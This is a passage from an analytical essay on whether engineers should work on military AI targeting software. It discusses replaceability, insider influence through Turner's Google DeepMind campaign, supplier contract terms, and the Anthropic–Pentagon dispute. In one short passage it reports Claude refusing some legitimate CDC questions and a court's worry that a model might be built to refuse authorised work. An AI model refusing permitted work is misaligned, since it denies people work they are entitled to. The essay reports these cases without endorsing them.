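The records should also show what kinds of target the military attacks and how many civilian deaths it accepts for each, so that a lower threshold doesn't go unnoticed. They should include rejected targets too, because if Maven doubles the number of proposals an office considers but reviewers reject most of the extra ones, the number of strikes may hardly change. Independent investigators would need to count the dead, separating deaths in mistaken strikes from incidental deaths where they can. If premise 3 is true, both should fall over the whole campaign, not just per strike.

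## Working out what one engineer's presence changes

Premise 4 is that this engineer's presence makes a difference. Even if targeting software reduces total harm, she can't take credit for the whole reduction, because most of it would probably happen without her.

### Comparing her with her replacement

Replaceability is how far someone else would do the same work if a given person did not. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, William MacAskill (2013) imagines Sophie, a charity doctor who saves ten lives a week. Charity jobs are competitive, so if she turned hers down, a slightly less efficient doctor who saves nine would take it. Sophie's presence therefore saves only one extra life a week.

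An engineer can make the same comparison for harm:

engineer's effect = harm with her likely replacement − harm with her

A positive result means that her presence reduces harm.

Suppose an air force carries out 10,000 strikes and each mistaken one kills five people (all figures are invented). With manual methods, 10 per cent of the strikes are mistaken and 5,000 people die. If an engineer refuses to build the targeting software and her replacement does it, the error rate is 5.1 per cent and 2,550 people die. If she stays, she builds better checks that lower the rate to 5 per cent, which prevents ten more mistakes and saves 50 more lives.

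The software saves 2,450 lives even without her checks, so she can't credit those lives to her decision to stay. If 200 people work on it and each claims all 2,450, they claim 490,000 lives between them, when manual methods would have killed only 5,000 people. The 2,450 figure helps in deciding whether anyone should build the software, but not whether she should stay.

Suppose she also makes the system 1 per cent faster than her replacement would, and the air force uses the time to carry out 100 more strikes. At a 5 per cent error rate, five of these are mistaken and 25 people die, which halves the benefit of her checks. If she makes it 3 per cent faster, the 300 additional strikes kill 75 people by mistake, and her presence does more harm than good.

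| | Strikes | Error rate | Deaths from mistakes | Engineer's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement | 10,000 | 5.1% | 2,550 | |
| Engineer, same speed | 10,000 | 5% | 2,500 | 50 lives saved |
| Engineer, 1% faster | 10,100 | 5% | 2,525 | 25 lives saved |
| Engineer, 3% faster | 10,300 | 5% | 2,575 | 25 lives lost |

The two effects cancel out at a speed-up of 2 per cent, or about a third of 1 per cent if each correct strike also kills one bystander. An engineer could easily miss this, because she can point to a new check, but a gain in speed may come from dozens of small changes that nobody adds up.

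Her replacement might speed the system up more than she would, which is the most favourable case for staying. If he would have made it 3 per cent faster and she makes it only 1 per cent faster, her presence saves about 100 lives.

The formula leaves out what happens in other jobs. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference*, points out that replacements form a chain, so the full effect of a choice includes every step in it. If the engineer takes the job, the runner-up works somewhere else, perhaps on hospital software or missile guidance. If she leaves, her next employer gains an engineer and turns another candidate away. She can rarely trace the chain far, but she should at least compare staying with the best job she would otherwise take.

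### George and the more zealous chemist

Bernard Williams described the best-known case of a worse replacement in *Utilitarianism* (Smart and Williams, 1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The older chemist isn't keen on them either, but he says that if George refuses, the job will go to a rival with no such scruples, who will probably pursue the research with greater zeal. He is making the offer partly because this rival worries him.

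Utilitarians judge acts by how much happiness they produce overall, so they conclude that George should accept the job. The replacement formula gives the same answer. Williams thinks this answer is wrong for George, and he also objects to how utilitarians reach it.

Williams criticises what he calls negative responsibility, the idea that we are as responsible for what we fail to prevent as for what we do ourselves. On this view, the rival's plans help determine what George must do. But George's opposition to these weapons may be a commitment he has built his life around. Williams thinks it is absurd to demand that he set it aside because other people's plans have changed the calculation of consequences. He calls the demand, "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity". By integrity he means acting from one's own deepest convictions.

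A utilitarian can reply that George's distress counts, but as one man's distress it weighs little against the people the rival's weapons might kill. Refusing would then be squeamish and self-indulgent. The reply seems even stronger for targeting software, because the engineer's clean conscience does nothing for a family killed in a strike that her check would have stopped.

Williams answers that George's reluctance expresses a judgement that taking the job would be wrong, not just an unpleasant feeling, and calling it squeamish doesn't show that the judgement is mistaken. In a later essay, *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*, he adds that people are self-indulgent when they care more about their image of themselves as virtuous than about what others need. An engineer who refuses because she won't help to kill people needn't be thinking about herself. Williams also notes that utilitarians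 can be self-indulgent too. An example would be an engineer who stays because she likes to see herself as the one conscientious person in the building.

Williams didn't think integrity always outweighs lives. He also describes Jim, a traveller who can save nineteen captives by shooting a twentieth, when soldiers will otherwise kill all twenty. Williams supposes the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot. He suggests it may matter that the people at risk are real and present, rather than hypothetical, in the future or elsewhere.

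An engineer who updated Maven in March 2026 was in a position between George's and Jim's. The people at risk were far away, but American forces were already bombing them. Her integrity is therefore a weaker reason to refuse than George's, provided that staying would save lives. But Jim knows exactly what his choice will do, and the captives are begging him to accept. The engineer can't assume that the people being bombed would want her to stay, because her work may speed up the bombing.

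MacAskill accepts for the sake of argument that George has a strong reason to refuse, but thinks many people in controversial jobs aren't like him. Some have no deep commitment against the work, and others have one that rests on a mistake. He gives the example of Friedrich Engels, who worked against his convictions without losing his integrity when he kept a job he hated at a capitalist firm to fund Karl Marx's research. So it matters what the engineer objects to. If she opposes targeting software because it kills civilians, and her presence would mean fewer civilian deaths, her own commitment gives her a reason to stay. But the fact that a replacement might do more harm doesn't address her objection if she is against helping to kill anyone.

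### When someone else will do it

The philosopher Jonathan Glover shares the utilitarian's focus on results, but he doesn't readily excuse the weapons scientist. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), he notes that if "someone else will do it" were always a good defence, it would also excuse hired killers and police torturers.

Glover separates this defence from the claim that one's own part is too small to matter. He imagines 100 armed bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch. A week later they feel guilty, so each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the 100 bowls. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, but all the bowls are empty again. Glover concludes that when harm is a matter of degree, a contribution too small to notice still counts as a fraction of the harm.

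The same applies to speed. If 100 engineers each make a target approval screen slightly quicker, reviewers may not notice any single change, but together the changes could halve the time they spend on each target. Each engineer is then responsible for a share of the result. This doesn't settle what would have happened if one of them had refused, since someone else might have made her change.

Glover answers by looking at side effects. A scientist who turns down weapons research can look for more useful work, which the runner-up might not have done if rejected for the job. Refusing on principle may slightly change what colleagues think of the field, whereas a rejected candidate will probably just complain about the shortage of posts. Each refusal can also make the next more likely. But Glover admits that these effects sometimes favour taking the job. An obscure scientist with a large family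 and no other prospects may do little good by refusing.

Glover also considers a scientist who takes the job and works as slowly as he can without being fired. The scientist has to lie all the time, and Glover thinks the habit may spread to the rest of his life. MacAskill is more favourable to such plans. He cites Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately kept them inefficient and used the profits to save 1,200 Jews. But an engineer who copied Schindler by doing bad work on targeting software could make things worse, because a poor detector may mark the wrong building.

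Even if someone else would do the work without her, an engineer who joins can add to what gets done. When Hong Kong's police used British tear gas on protesters in 2014, Britain's foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, said that they could have bought it from the United States. Christensen replies in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm* that an additional seller can drive down prices and so let an oppressive government buy more weapons. Similarly, a company that hires every qualified engineer it can find would hire both her and a rival, so by joining she makes the team larger.

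Christensen also thinks there is something wrong with approving an arms sale without checking whether the sale will make a difference, even if it turns out to make none. An engineer who says that someone else would have built her feature should have some evidence.

### Advice on harmful jobs

MacAskill argues that people can often do more good by earning a high salary in a controversial industry, including the arms industry, and giving much of it away. He adds that if someone would do less harm in such a job than her replacement, she has a reason to take it even without the donations. But he doesn't think a small net benefit is enough when she would cause harm that wouldn't otherwise happen. It doesn't seem right, for instance, to bomb a factory and kill 100 civilians to save 101 others.

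80,000 Hours, the careers organisation he helped to found, is more cautious. Its article *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, which he co-wrote, advises against careers that directly cause significant harm, even when the benefits seem greater and someone else would take the job anyway. The article, first published in June 2017 and updated since, lists weapons development among jobs that probably do too much harm, though 80,000 Hours says the list isn't based on thorough research.

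Part of the reasoning is that people overestimate the good they will do, especially if they stand to gain money or status. Harmful work can also damage a person's character and reputation, and make it more acceptable for others to take similar jobs. The first point matters in the invented example because the engineer's presence saves lives if she makes the system 1 per cent faster but leads to more deaths if she makes it 3 per cent faster, and she could hardly predict which it would be when she accepts the job.

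The article suggests that harm might be justified if the benefits are about 100 times larger, though people with different moral views might put the figure anywhere from 10 to 1,000. Below that level, it considers other factors, including whether the people harmed have consented. At a 1 per cent speed-up, the engineer saves 50 people and her work leads to the deaths of 25 others, who haven't consented, so the ratio is two to one. The article allows that benefits two to five times larger than the harm may be enough when the harm is only a side effect, so her case is borderline at best.

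This is stricter than the replacement formula, which counts any positive result in her favour. The stricter standard is reasonable because the 50 and the 25 are different people. Someone who dies in an additional strike would have lived if her replacement had taken the job, so she can't defend her part in his death by saying he would have died anyway.

80,000 Hours allows exceptions. It calls national security complicated because people working in it may do serious harm but may also prevent a great deal of it. It recommends that anyone who joins a harmful industry to improve it be cautious and seek advice from people outside. It also considers this plan more acceptable in a job that doesn't directly cause the harm, which favours an engineer who builds checks over one who builds the approval workflow.

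### What happened after Google left Maven

Project Maven shows what can happen when a whole company refuses. Google supplied computer vision for analysing drone footage. In June 2018, after staff protests, Google said it would not renew the contract, which was due to end the following year. Palantir took on the work and went well beyond it by building the Maven Smart System.

Google's departure did not stop Project Maven, which the military was using in October 2019 during the raid on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. The departure could still have delayed the project by several months or made its algorithms worse for a time. To find out, researchers would need the schedule from before Google left and test results for the algorithms that replaced Google's.

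The change of supplier may have mattered more than the delay. Palantir's leaders regard military work as a duty, so the company looks like George's zealous rival. But Colonel Cukor, who ran the project, already wanted a targeting map, and he might have hired Palantir to build it even if Google had stayed. We also don't know whether Google's engineers would have made fewer mistakes than Palantir's. The Pentagon could replace Google, but the case doesn't show whether the replacement did more harm.

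The Pentagon had also made suppliers easy to replace by having a lead contractor rotate companies through the project. A single engineer at one of these companies would usually be even easier to replace. Google's refusal didn't last, and by May 2026 it had agreed to provide AI for classified military networks.

### One refusal and many

A group of engineers can be much harder to replace than any one of its members. Work on classified systems requires a security clearance, which can take months to get, and few people have both a clearance and the right skills.

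Suppose a targeting team has 40 engineers, and ten other people are qualified, cleared and willing to join (these numbers are invented too). If one engineer leaves, the company hires one of the ten and little changes. If 20 leave, it hires all ten, but each resignation after the tenth leaves a post empty until the company can get someone else trained or cleared. How easily the company can replace an engineer therefore depends partly on how many colleagues leave at about the same time.

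A post on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's blog cites Allen, a critic of MacAskill's approach who says he spent over three decades on Wall Street. Allen asks how much everyone who turned mortgages into securities would have to give to charity to undo the harm they caused, and answers, "More than they have ever made." Each of them could have said, perhaps correctly, that a replacement would have done the same. That could be true of everyone in the industry while the industry as a whole did enormous damage.

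An engineer deciding alone should compare herself with her replacement, while engineers who can act together should ask what would happen if they all left. But leaving their posts empty may not reduce harm. If the company assigns its remaining staff to the features its customer most wants, it may keep the fast approval screen on schedule and abandon the no-strike warning. A group that wants to slow the strikes therefore has to consider which work would stop first.

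### Applying the argument to the good she does

An engineer who uses replaceability to excuse the harm she does has to apply it to the good she does as well. If someone else would have built both the approval button and the no-strike warning, her presence adds little to the deaths the button leads to or the lives the warning saves. MacAskill's point about Sophie applies here, because a company that hires well will have a runner-up who is nearly as good.

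When the engineer and her replacement would do much the same work, the formula gives a result close to zero. Premise 4 then fails, and so does the harm-reduction case for staying, although she may still be allowed to stay. The result also doesn't show whether she is complicit, since she can share responsibility for a strike that would have happened without her. Her choice then depends more on what else she could do with her time and on whether the work conflicts with her convictions.

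She can avoid this problem if her replacement would have built the harmful features but not the protective ones, which is sometimes plausible. A contract might specify how many targets the system must process in an hour but not require it to show the date of each satellite image. Any competent engineer would then meet the speed requirement, but the dates might appear only because she insisted on them.

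To find out what her presence changes, an engineer could list the protective features she added that no contract required, and check whether her predecessor or engineers on similar teams had built similar ones. She could also look at what happened to those features while she was on leave. Her manager's opinion is weaker evidence, because a manager who wants to keep her has a reason to say her replacement would be worse. George had only the older chemist's word for what his rival would do.

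## Judging how much influence an insider has

An engineer who stays because she would do better than her replacement assumes that other people will let her. Qureshi's second bet was that "being in the room is better than not". Whether that is true depends on which decision the engineer hopes to change and who makes it.

An engineer usually decides design details herself, such as whether an approval screen shows the date of a satellite image. Her firm sets the rules for the product, including which uses it forbids and which safeguards a customer can switch off. The customer decides how to use the product, including how old the intelligence behind a strike can be and how many bystanders' deaths to accept.

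An engineer's objection changes an outcome only if the person in charge considers it and agrees with it, and nobody later reverses the change. Multiplying the chances of these three steps gives a rough measure of her influence.

| Change she wants | Someone considers it | They agree | The change lasts | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show image dates on the screen | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 50% |
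| Forbid one use in every contract | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 3% |
| Make commanders wait for a fresh check | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5% |

Suppose the image dates would save 20 lives and the contract ban would save 1,000. Her expected contribution is about 10 lives from the dates and 30 from the ban, before she allows for what her replacement would do. She can count only 30 lives for the ban rather than 1,000, but a small chance of changing a company's rules can still be a better reason to stay than firm control over a screen.

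### Voice and exit

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Someone unhappy with an organisation can leave, which he calls exit, or stay and try to change it, which he calls voice. A credible threat of exit strengthens voice, because managers listen more carefully to a person who might leave. But if the people who care most leave at the first disappointment, the organisation loses those most likely to complain. Loyalty can keep them there long enough for voice to work.

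Hirschman also described how dissenters who stay can lose influence. He noticed how few officials resigned in protest from Lyndon Johnson's administration over the Vietnam War. Drawing on James Thomson, who had worked in it, he explained that the administration gave its doubters a recognised role. Colleagues expected the official dissenter to object, heard him out and carried on, while the dissenter felt he had done his duty. He lost power because everyone could predict that he would object and then stay. An engineer who is free to speak in every meeting could be in the same position.

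### Turner's campaign at Google DeepMind

In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner, a former research scientist there, gives an unusually detailed account of trying to change an AI company from the inside. In January 2026, after federal officers shot two people dead, he set out to stop Google from selling cloud services to the agencies involved. He soon broadened the campaign to oppose "any lawful use", a contract term the Pentagon was pressing AI companies to accept, which lets a government use a product for any purpose it considers legal. Turner wanted Google to refuse the term because it would allow autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

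Turner looked for people whose departure would hurt Google. He judged that the company wouldn't care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit, but might care a great deal about losing Jeff Dean, its chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini AI project. Dean had signed a 2018 pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. At Dean's suggestion, Turner emailed the chief executives of Google, Google DeepMind and Google Cloud, but none replied.

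Turner also sought help from outsiders. At a conference in Paris in February, he asked Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for over a decade, to mobilise the field. By Turner's account, Russell agreed to seek a statement from the association that ran the conference, and the association's director promised to poll its members. Neither the statement nor the poll appeared.

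Dean did more than most. In March he publicly broke with Google's silence by signing a court brief that supported Anthropic against the Pentagon. About 250 colleagues had signed a petition asking him to act. Turner proposed over lunch on 17 March that Dean lead a new review body, but Dean didn't take up the idea.

The review body was part of a 25-page framework that Turner wrote on his own time, with advice from experts in military and surveillance law. The framework's contract language ruled out autonomous targeting without human control and untargeted profiling, but allowed uses such as missile defence. The chief scientist would choose the reviewers, and Google Cloud would get two of the seven seats. The reviewers could delay a contract by at most ten days. Their role was only advisory, but a yearly report to all AI staff would disclose any case in which executives overrode them. Executives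 who wanted to dissolve the body would have to give notice and reveal any unresolved breaches.

Senior managers told Turner not to worry, because Google's leaders cared about these issues and wouldn't sign an "any lawful use" deal. He circulated a memo explaining why he thought they would sign one. On 1 April he sent the framework directly to Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. Their junior colleagues seemed enthusiastic but said an answer would take months. The senior staff never gave him an answer.

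Google signed its Pentagon deal in late April and never announced it internally. Alex Turner learned of it from a group chat at 11:45 one night. He describes the deal's ethical terms as "should not" wording that doesn't bind the Pentagon. *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, a shorter version of his essay, gives his leaving date as 9 June. He left without another job.

By the measure above, his framework failed at the first stage, because nobody with authority properly considered it. The campaign may still have had some effect. Turner quotes a New York Times report from March that some Pentagon officials were reluctant to rely on Google because it had dropped Project Maven in 2018, and that the employees' signatures on the court brief added to their concern. If so, Google's earlier exit gave its employees more influence eight years later, though not enough to stop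 the deal.

Turner's conclusion about Dean is less secure. He guesses that Dean never threatened to resign, because a threat would have led to at least some binding limits in the contract. But Turner accepts that the Pentagon would have refused his framework. A threat from Dean might have made Google ask for limits that the Pentagon wouldn't grant, in which case only walking away would have helped. Turner doesn't say what Dean told him at lunch, and he had no access to executives' private conversations.

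### Google's case for a seat at the table

Hassabis has argued that Google needs to work with governments so that democratic values prevail. In February 2025 he co-wrote the announcement that removed the ban on weapons and surveillance from Google's AI principles. The company now asks whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms. EconoTimes reports that Google also says it applies oversight to its public-sector work.

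Turner acknowledges that Google stopped bidding for a drone contract after an ethics review, which is some evidence that its reviewers can sometimes stop a project. But they could do so because they knew what the drones were for. Under "any lawful use" terms, a company agrees before it knows the particular uses, so its reviewers have much less to assess.

Hassabis also has a general reason for preferring influence to rules. He told his biographer that he had once wanted safety guarantees that didn't depend on trust, but later put his energy into building trust and having a say when safety issues came up. Turner questions whether insiders have this influence. If they couldn't obtain one binding term in so clear a case, he doubts they could in any other. He concedes that Hassabis's presence may have averted something worse.

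Google's leaders could also have been saving their influence for other matters, such as whether to release a dangerous model. This is reasonable in principle, because an executive can threaten to resign only once or twice before colleagues stop believing it, and a military contract that rivals will sign anyway may not be the best time to do so. Turner answers that saving influence explains why someone would avoid a public statement that uses it up, but not why they would refuse private help that doesn't, such as an introduction. He also thinks that people who let a pledge lapse make their next commitment less believable.

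The defence is hard to test from outside, because an executive who is saving influence looks the same as one who has none. An insider can test it on herself by naming the decision she is saving her influence for. If she can't name one, she could use the same excuse for staying silent about every contract. After Dean left Google in August, Turner added a note to his essay saying that no public information links the departure to the deal.

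### What a contract lets a supplier see and stop

A supplier's influence over the customer depends on a few contract terms. A term allowing "any lawful use" removes the supplier's own rules on how its product may be used and leaves only the law, which the government's lawyers interpret first. In January 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put this term in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

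A supplier may also have to accept that it has no veto over operations. Joel Thayer argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that the military faces operational uncertainty when an essential AI supplier keeps control over lawful uses. His concern is fair, because a commander shouldn't discover during a battle that a company's policy forbids the next step, and voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. Someone who agrees with Lonsdale that elected representatives should decide on war will find this persuasive. But a company still doesn't have to sell its product for every use, because it can state its limits before the sale.

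Safety filters determine which requests a model refuses, and a customer may want the supplier to loosen them. Drawing on records released after a lawsuit, Sam Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates". It may have had a legitimate reason, since filters can also block reasonable questions. In 2025 an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some questions from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, which presumably had good reasons to ask them. But an engineer who relies on a filter as a safeguard needs to know who can change it.

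Classified networks limit what the supplier can see. Managers at Google reassured Turner that the military would have access only through a programming interface, which normally sends each request to the supplier's own computers. He suspects that Google instead installs servers inside the government's isolated systems, where its staff couldn't monitor anything. His guess is plausible, since a commander is unlikely to send mission plans to a company's data centre.

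The table compares the three companies' terms. Anthropic's column describes its position before the Pentagon cut ties with it, and Google's column relies on Turner because Google hasn't published its contract.

| | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | Any lawful use | All lawful purposes, with some stated limits | Uses allowed by a special usage policy |
| Autonomous weapons | Non-binding wording | Forbidden where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | Lethal autonomous warfare forbidden |
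| Surveillance of Americans | Non-binding wording | Deliberate domestic surveillance forbidden | Mass surveillance forbidden |
| What the supplier can see | Probably very little | Enough to check its limits, according to OpenAI | Neither the requests nor the uses |
| What it can stop | Nothing, as far as Turner can tell | Requests its filters catch; it can also end the contract after a breach | Nothing once it has delivered a model |

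OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes parts of the company's contract with the Pentagon (also called the Department of War since 2025). The limit on autonomous weapons applies "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", and the Pentagon writes some of those rules itself. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so a later change wouldn't loosen it. However, only one Pentagon directive is dated in the published wording on weapons.

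OpenAI puts more weight on its technical safeguards. It runs the model only in the cloud, controls its own filters and has staff with security clearances working alongside the military. It argues that the model couldn't power a fully autonomous weapon, because it would have to run on the weapon itself. But a model in the cloud can rank targets for an officer at headquarters. OpenAI's safeguards would allow this, since a person makes the decision.

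On paper, OpenAI accepted weaker limits than Anthropic, but it says it can check whether the Pentagon obeys them, which Anthropic couldn't do with its own bans. As far as the public can tell, none of the three companies' terms forbids ordinary targeting in which a person approves each strike. So a safeguard against an outdated school record would have to come from a design feature or the military's own rules.

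Three days after reaching the agreement, OpenAI announced that it had secured additional surveillance terms forbidding the deliberate tracking of Americans, including through commercially bought data. A supplier can sometimes change a contract after signing it, at least when the customer says it never planned to do what the new terms forbid.

### Anthropic's two limits

Anthropic was much more involved in military work than its later dispute might suggest. Its model Claude ran inside Maven during the first strikes on Iran, and its usage policy for the Pentagon allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how the relationship broke down.

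In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law wasn't written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

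Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto. He said that if Anthropic didn't agree within three days, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or use emergency powers to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label. He also required Anthropic to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months during the changeover. The bombing of Iran began the next day, so the military went on using Claude in a major air campaign after Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms.

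The Pentagon's written justification shows how little influence a supplier may have over the customer's decisions. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, complained that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. He later explained that Anthropic had said the Pentagon would need to call it in real time for an exception to one of its limits. He also faulted the company because an executive had questioned the use of Claude during an operation, even though Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. In this case the customer treated a question as a sign of hostility, which matters to any engineer who hopes her employer will ask hard questions about particular strikes.

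On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. Anthropic couldn't see, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had it, and the military tested each new model before using it. She also said the Pentagon was free to choose a different supplier.

A month later, Anthropic lost a separate case about a second supply-chain law. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 that the Pentagon could keep the label. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse authorised national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Lin had focused mainly on whether Anthropic could interfere with a model it had already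 delivered, while Katsas focused mainly on how it might build one.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Samuel Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. The label was still in force at the start of December 2026.

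The working relationship had mostly ended by then. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that in September officials expected to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October. But the government as a whole hadn't cut the company off. Lin noted that several agencies had discussed or begun using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, in the spring. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, describes some disagreement within the administration about the company.

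Anthropic's leaders had real influence over what the company would sell because they accepted the consequences of refusing, but they had almost none over how the military used what it already had. A single engineer at a supplier can expect less influence over both.

### The Pentagon's civilian-protection programme

People inside the military are closer than engineers to decisions about how targeting software is used, and from 2022 some of them worked under an official programme to reduce civilian harm. Lloyd Austin, then defense secretary, ordered it after the Kabul drone strike and the New York Times's investigation of earlier air strikes. His action plan of August 2022 addressed many of the failures that engineers hope to fix. Staff were to study how civilians live near potential targets, guard against confirmation bias, and investigate reports of harm consistently. The plan also created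 a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to advise commanders, which Congress wrote into law that December. A year later the Pentagon turned much of the plan into a standing instruction.

Wes Bryant, who had called in air strikes in Air Force special operations, led the centre's assessments of civilian harm. He knew how strikes worked, his office had a legal basis, and the defense secretary had asked for the work. An engineer at a software company would rarely have any of these advantages.

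In 2025 the new leadership under Hegseth cut the programme heavily, including its work on the no-strike list, and Bryant left. Requiring a centre by law didn't give it enough staff or make commanders take its advice.

The insiders passed the first two stages described earlier but failed the third. Senior officials considered and adopted their proposals, but those officials' successors undid much of the work within three years. Someone who builds a safeguard into software faces the same risk if the customer can switch it off.

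### Fewer deaths from air strikes in Afghanistan

An earlier effort inside the military achieved more. In 2008 the NATO-led force in Afghanistan set up a small cell to track the civilians it killed and injured. In May 2009 an American air strike on the village of Granai killed dozens of civilians. That July the new commander, General Stanley McChrystal, issued a directive that sharply limited air strikes on houses. Sarah Sewall, a Harvard scholar, and Larry Lewis, an analyst at a military research organisation, then studied civilian casualties for the military and recommended changes to training and procedures.

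The UN mission in Afghanistan attributed 828 civilian deaths to international and Afghan government forces in 2008, 596 in 2009 and 440 in 2010. Deaths from their air attacks fell from 359 in 2009 to 171 in 2010. Foreign troop numbers rose considerably over this period, so the decline wasn't simply due to less fighting. Total civilian deaths rose because insurgents killed more people.

The directive probably did more than the study, since deaths had begun to fall before Sewall and Lewis finished. But McChrystal could act partly because people inside the command had been counting the dead. He also had a military reason to listen, because he believed that each civilian death made more Afghans support the insurgents. Bryant's office had to persuade leaders who saw such limits as an obstacle.

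The Afghan gains didn't last either. The Trump administration loosened the rules for air strikes in 2017, and in 2019 the UN counted 700 civilian deaths from strikes by international and Afghan government forces. But the earlier restrictions probably saved hundreds of lives while they applied. Temporary influence can therefore be worth having, though an insider estimating its value should count only the years in which it worked.

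### Keeping a record

Public cases probably make insiders look less effective than they are. Turner could publish his account because he had left. An engineer who talks her manager out of a dangerous feature usually has to keep it confidential, and reporters rarely hear about a feature that nobody built. But people who have stayed have a reason to exaggerate what they achieve in private, so their confidence isn't much better evidence than the public cases.

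An engineer can judge her influence better by keeping her own record. Each time she objects to something, she could write down who had the power to change it, what they decided, and whether any change was still in place a year later. She should also note whether her manager believed she might leave, since Hirschman's official dissenter failed partly because nobody believed he might. If after two years she has improved ten screens but never changed a contract or a customer's decision, she has good evidence that she can improve screens, but she shouldn't justify staying by the hope of restraining a war.

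## Knowing when case-by-case reasoning has failed

An engineer can use a record of her influence to see what she has changed, but not to decide when to give up. Qureshi argued that people should judge grey areas case by case, but warned that this can become "a fully general argument for doing whatever the power structure wants". He also wrote that it is better to be in the room "even if you later have to leave and sound the alarm", but he didn't say what should make someone leave.

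### A contract she would turn down

A fully general argument, one that supports every choice that comes up, gives an engineer no guidance, because she would have reached the same answer whatever the customer had asked for. She can test the reasoning she uses to accept contracts by naming one that it would lead her to turn down.

An engineer who decides case by case should be able to name a contract she would refuse, and it has to be one that her customer might really offer. Almost anyone would refuse to build software for a genocide, so naming that example shows very little. Suppose an air force offers her three contracts: one for a no-strike warning, one for a faster approval screen, and one for a program that works out when suspected fighters are at home so that aircraft can bomb them there. She could say of each that the air force does more good than harm, that a less careful engineer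 would otherwise do the work, and that she can add safeguards. If she accepts the last contract for these reasons, she would accept almost anything.

To turn a contract down, she needs a claim that can be true of one contract and false of another. "This program will lower the number of civilians killed over the whole campaign" is probably true of the warning, possibly true of the approval screen, and probably false of the program that finds people at home, because their families are there too. "The air force does more good than harm" is either true for all three or false for all three, so she can't use it to choose between them.

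### Five ways the reasoning fails

The most obvious sign that case-by-case reasoning has failed is that the engineer has agreed to every request from her customer. The requests may all have been acceptable. But suppose she believes that one in ten from this customer deserves a refusal, and she has agreed to 30 in a row. If the requests were independent, the chance that all 30 were acceptable is 0.9 to the power of 30, or about 4 per cent. Either the customer is better than she thought, or she has missed something. Before she studies each new request, she could guard against this by writing down a version of it that she would refuse.

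Another failure is to compare each step only with the last. Suppose reviewers have ten minutes for each target, and every new release of the software cuts that by a fifth. The first cut leaves eight minutes, which may seem reasonable. After ten releases they have 64 seconds, although nobody proposed going from ten minutes to one. A sign of this failure is that proposals mention only the current version. The remedy is to compare each proposal with a fixed baseline, such as the system when she joined, and to ask whether she would have accepted all the changes at once. She should also write down why the baseline matters, because reviewers may have spent some of the original ten minutes waiting for a slow computer.

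Secrecy can hide the results the bet depends on. Qureshi relies on terrorist attacks that he can't describe, and some engineers don't even know which operations they are helping. Hossam Nasr, who worked on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, says he didn't know his work was contributing to Israel's military operations in Gaza, according to In These Times' *AI's Rise is Being Fueled by the Sprawling U.S. Military State* (2026). Google employees learned about their company's part in Project Maven partly from news reports.

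An engineer on a classified project may know more than outsiders do, but her managers choose what to tell her. Suppose her software helps in ten strikes and causes mistakes in ten others, and she hears about eight of the successes and one of the mistakes. The sign that her case-by-case reasoning has failed is that she can list many successes but few errors. She should ask to see the error reports, or ask someone with a security clearance who doesn't answer to her managers to read them and give her the totals. If the company refuses both, she shouldn't treat what she has heard as a fair sample.

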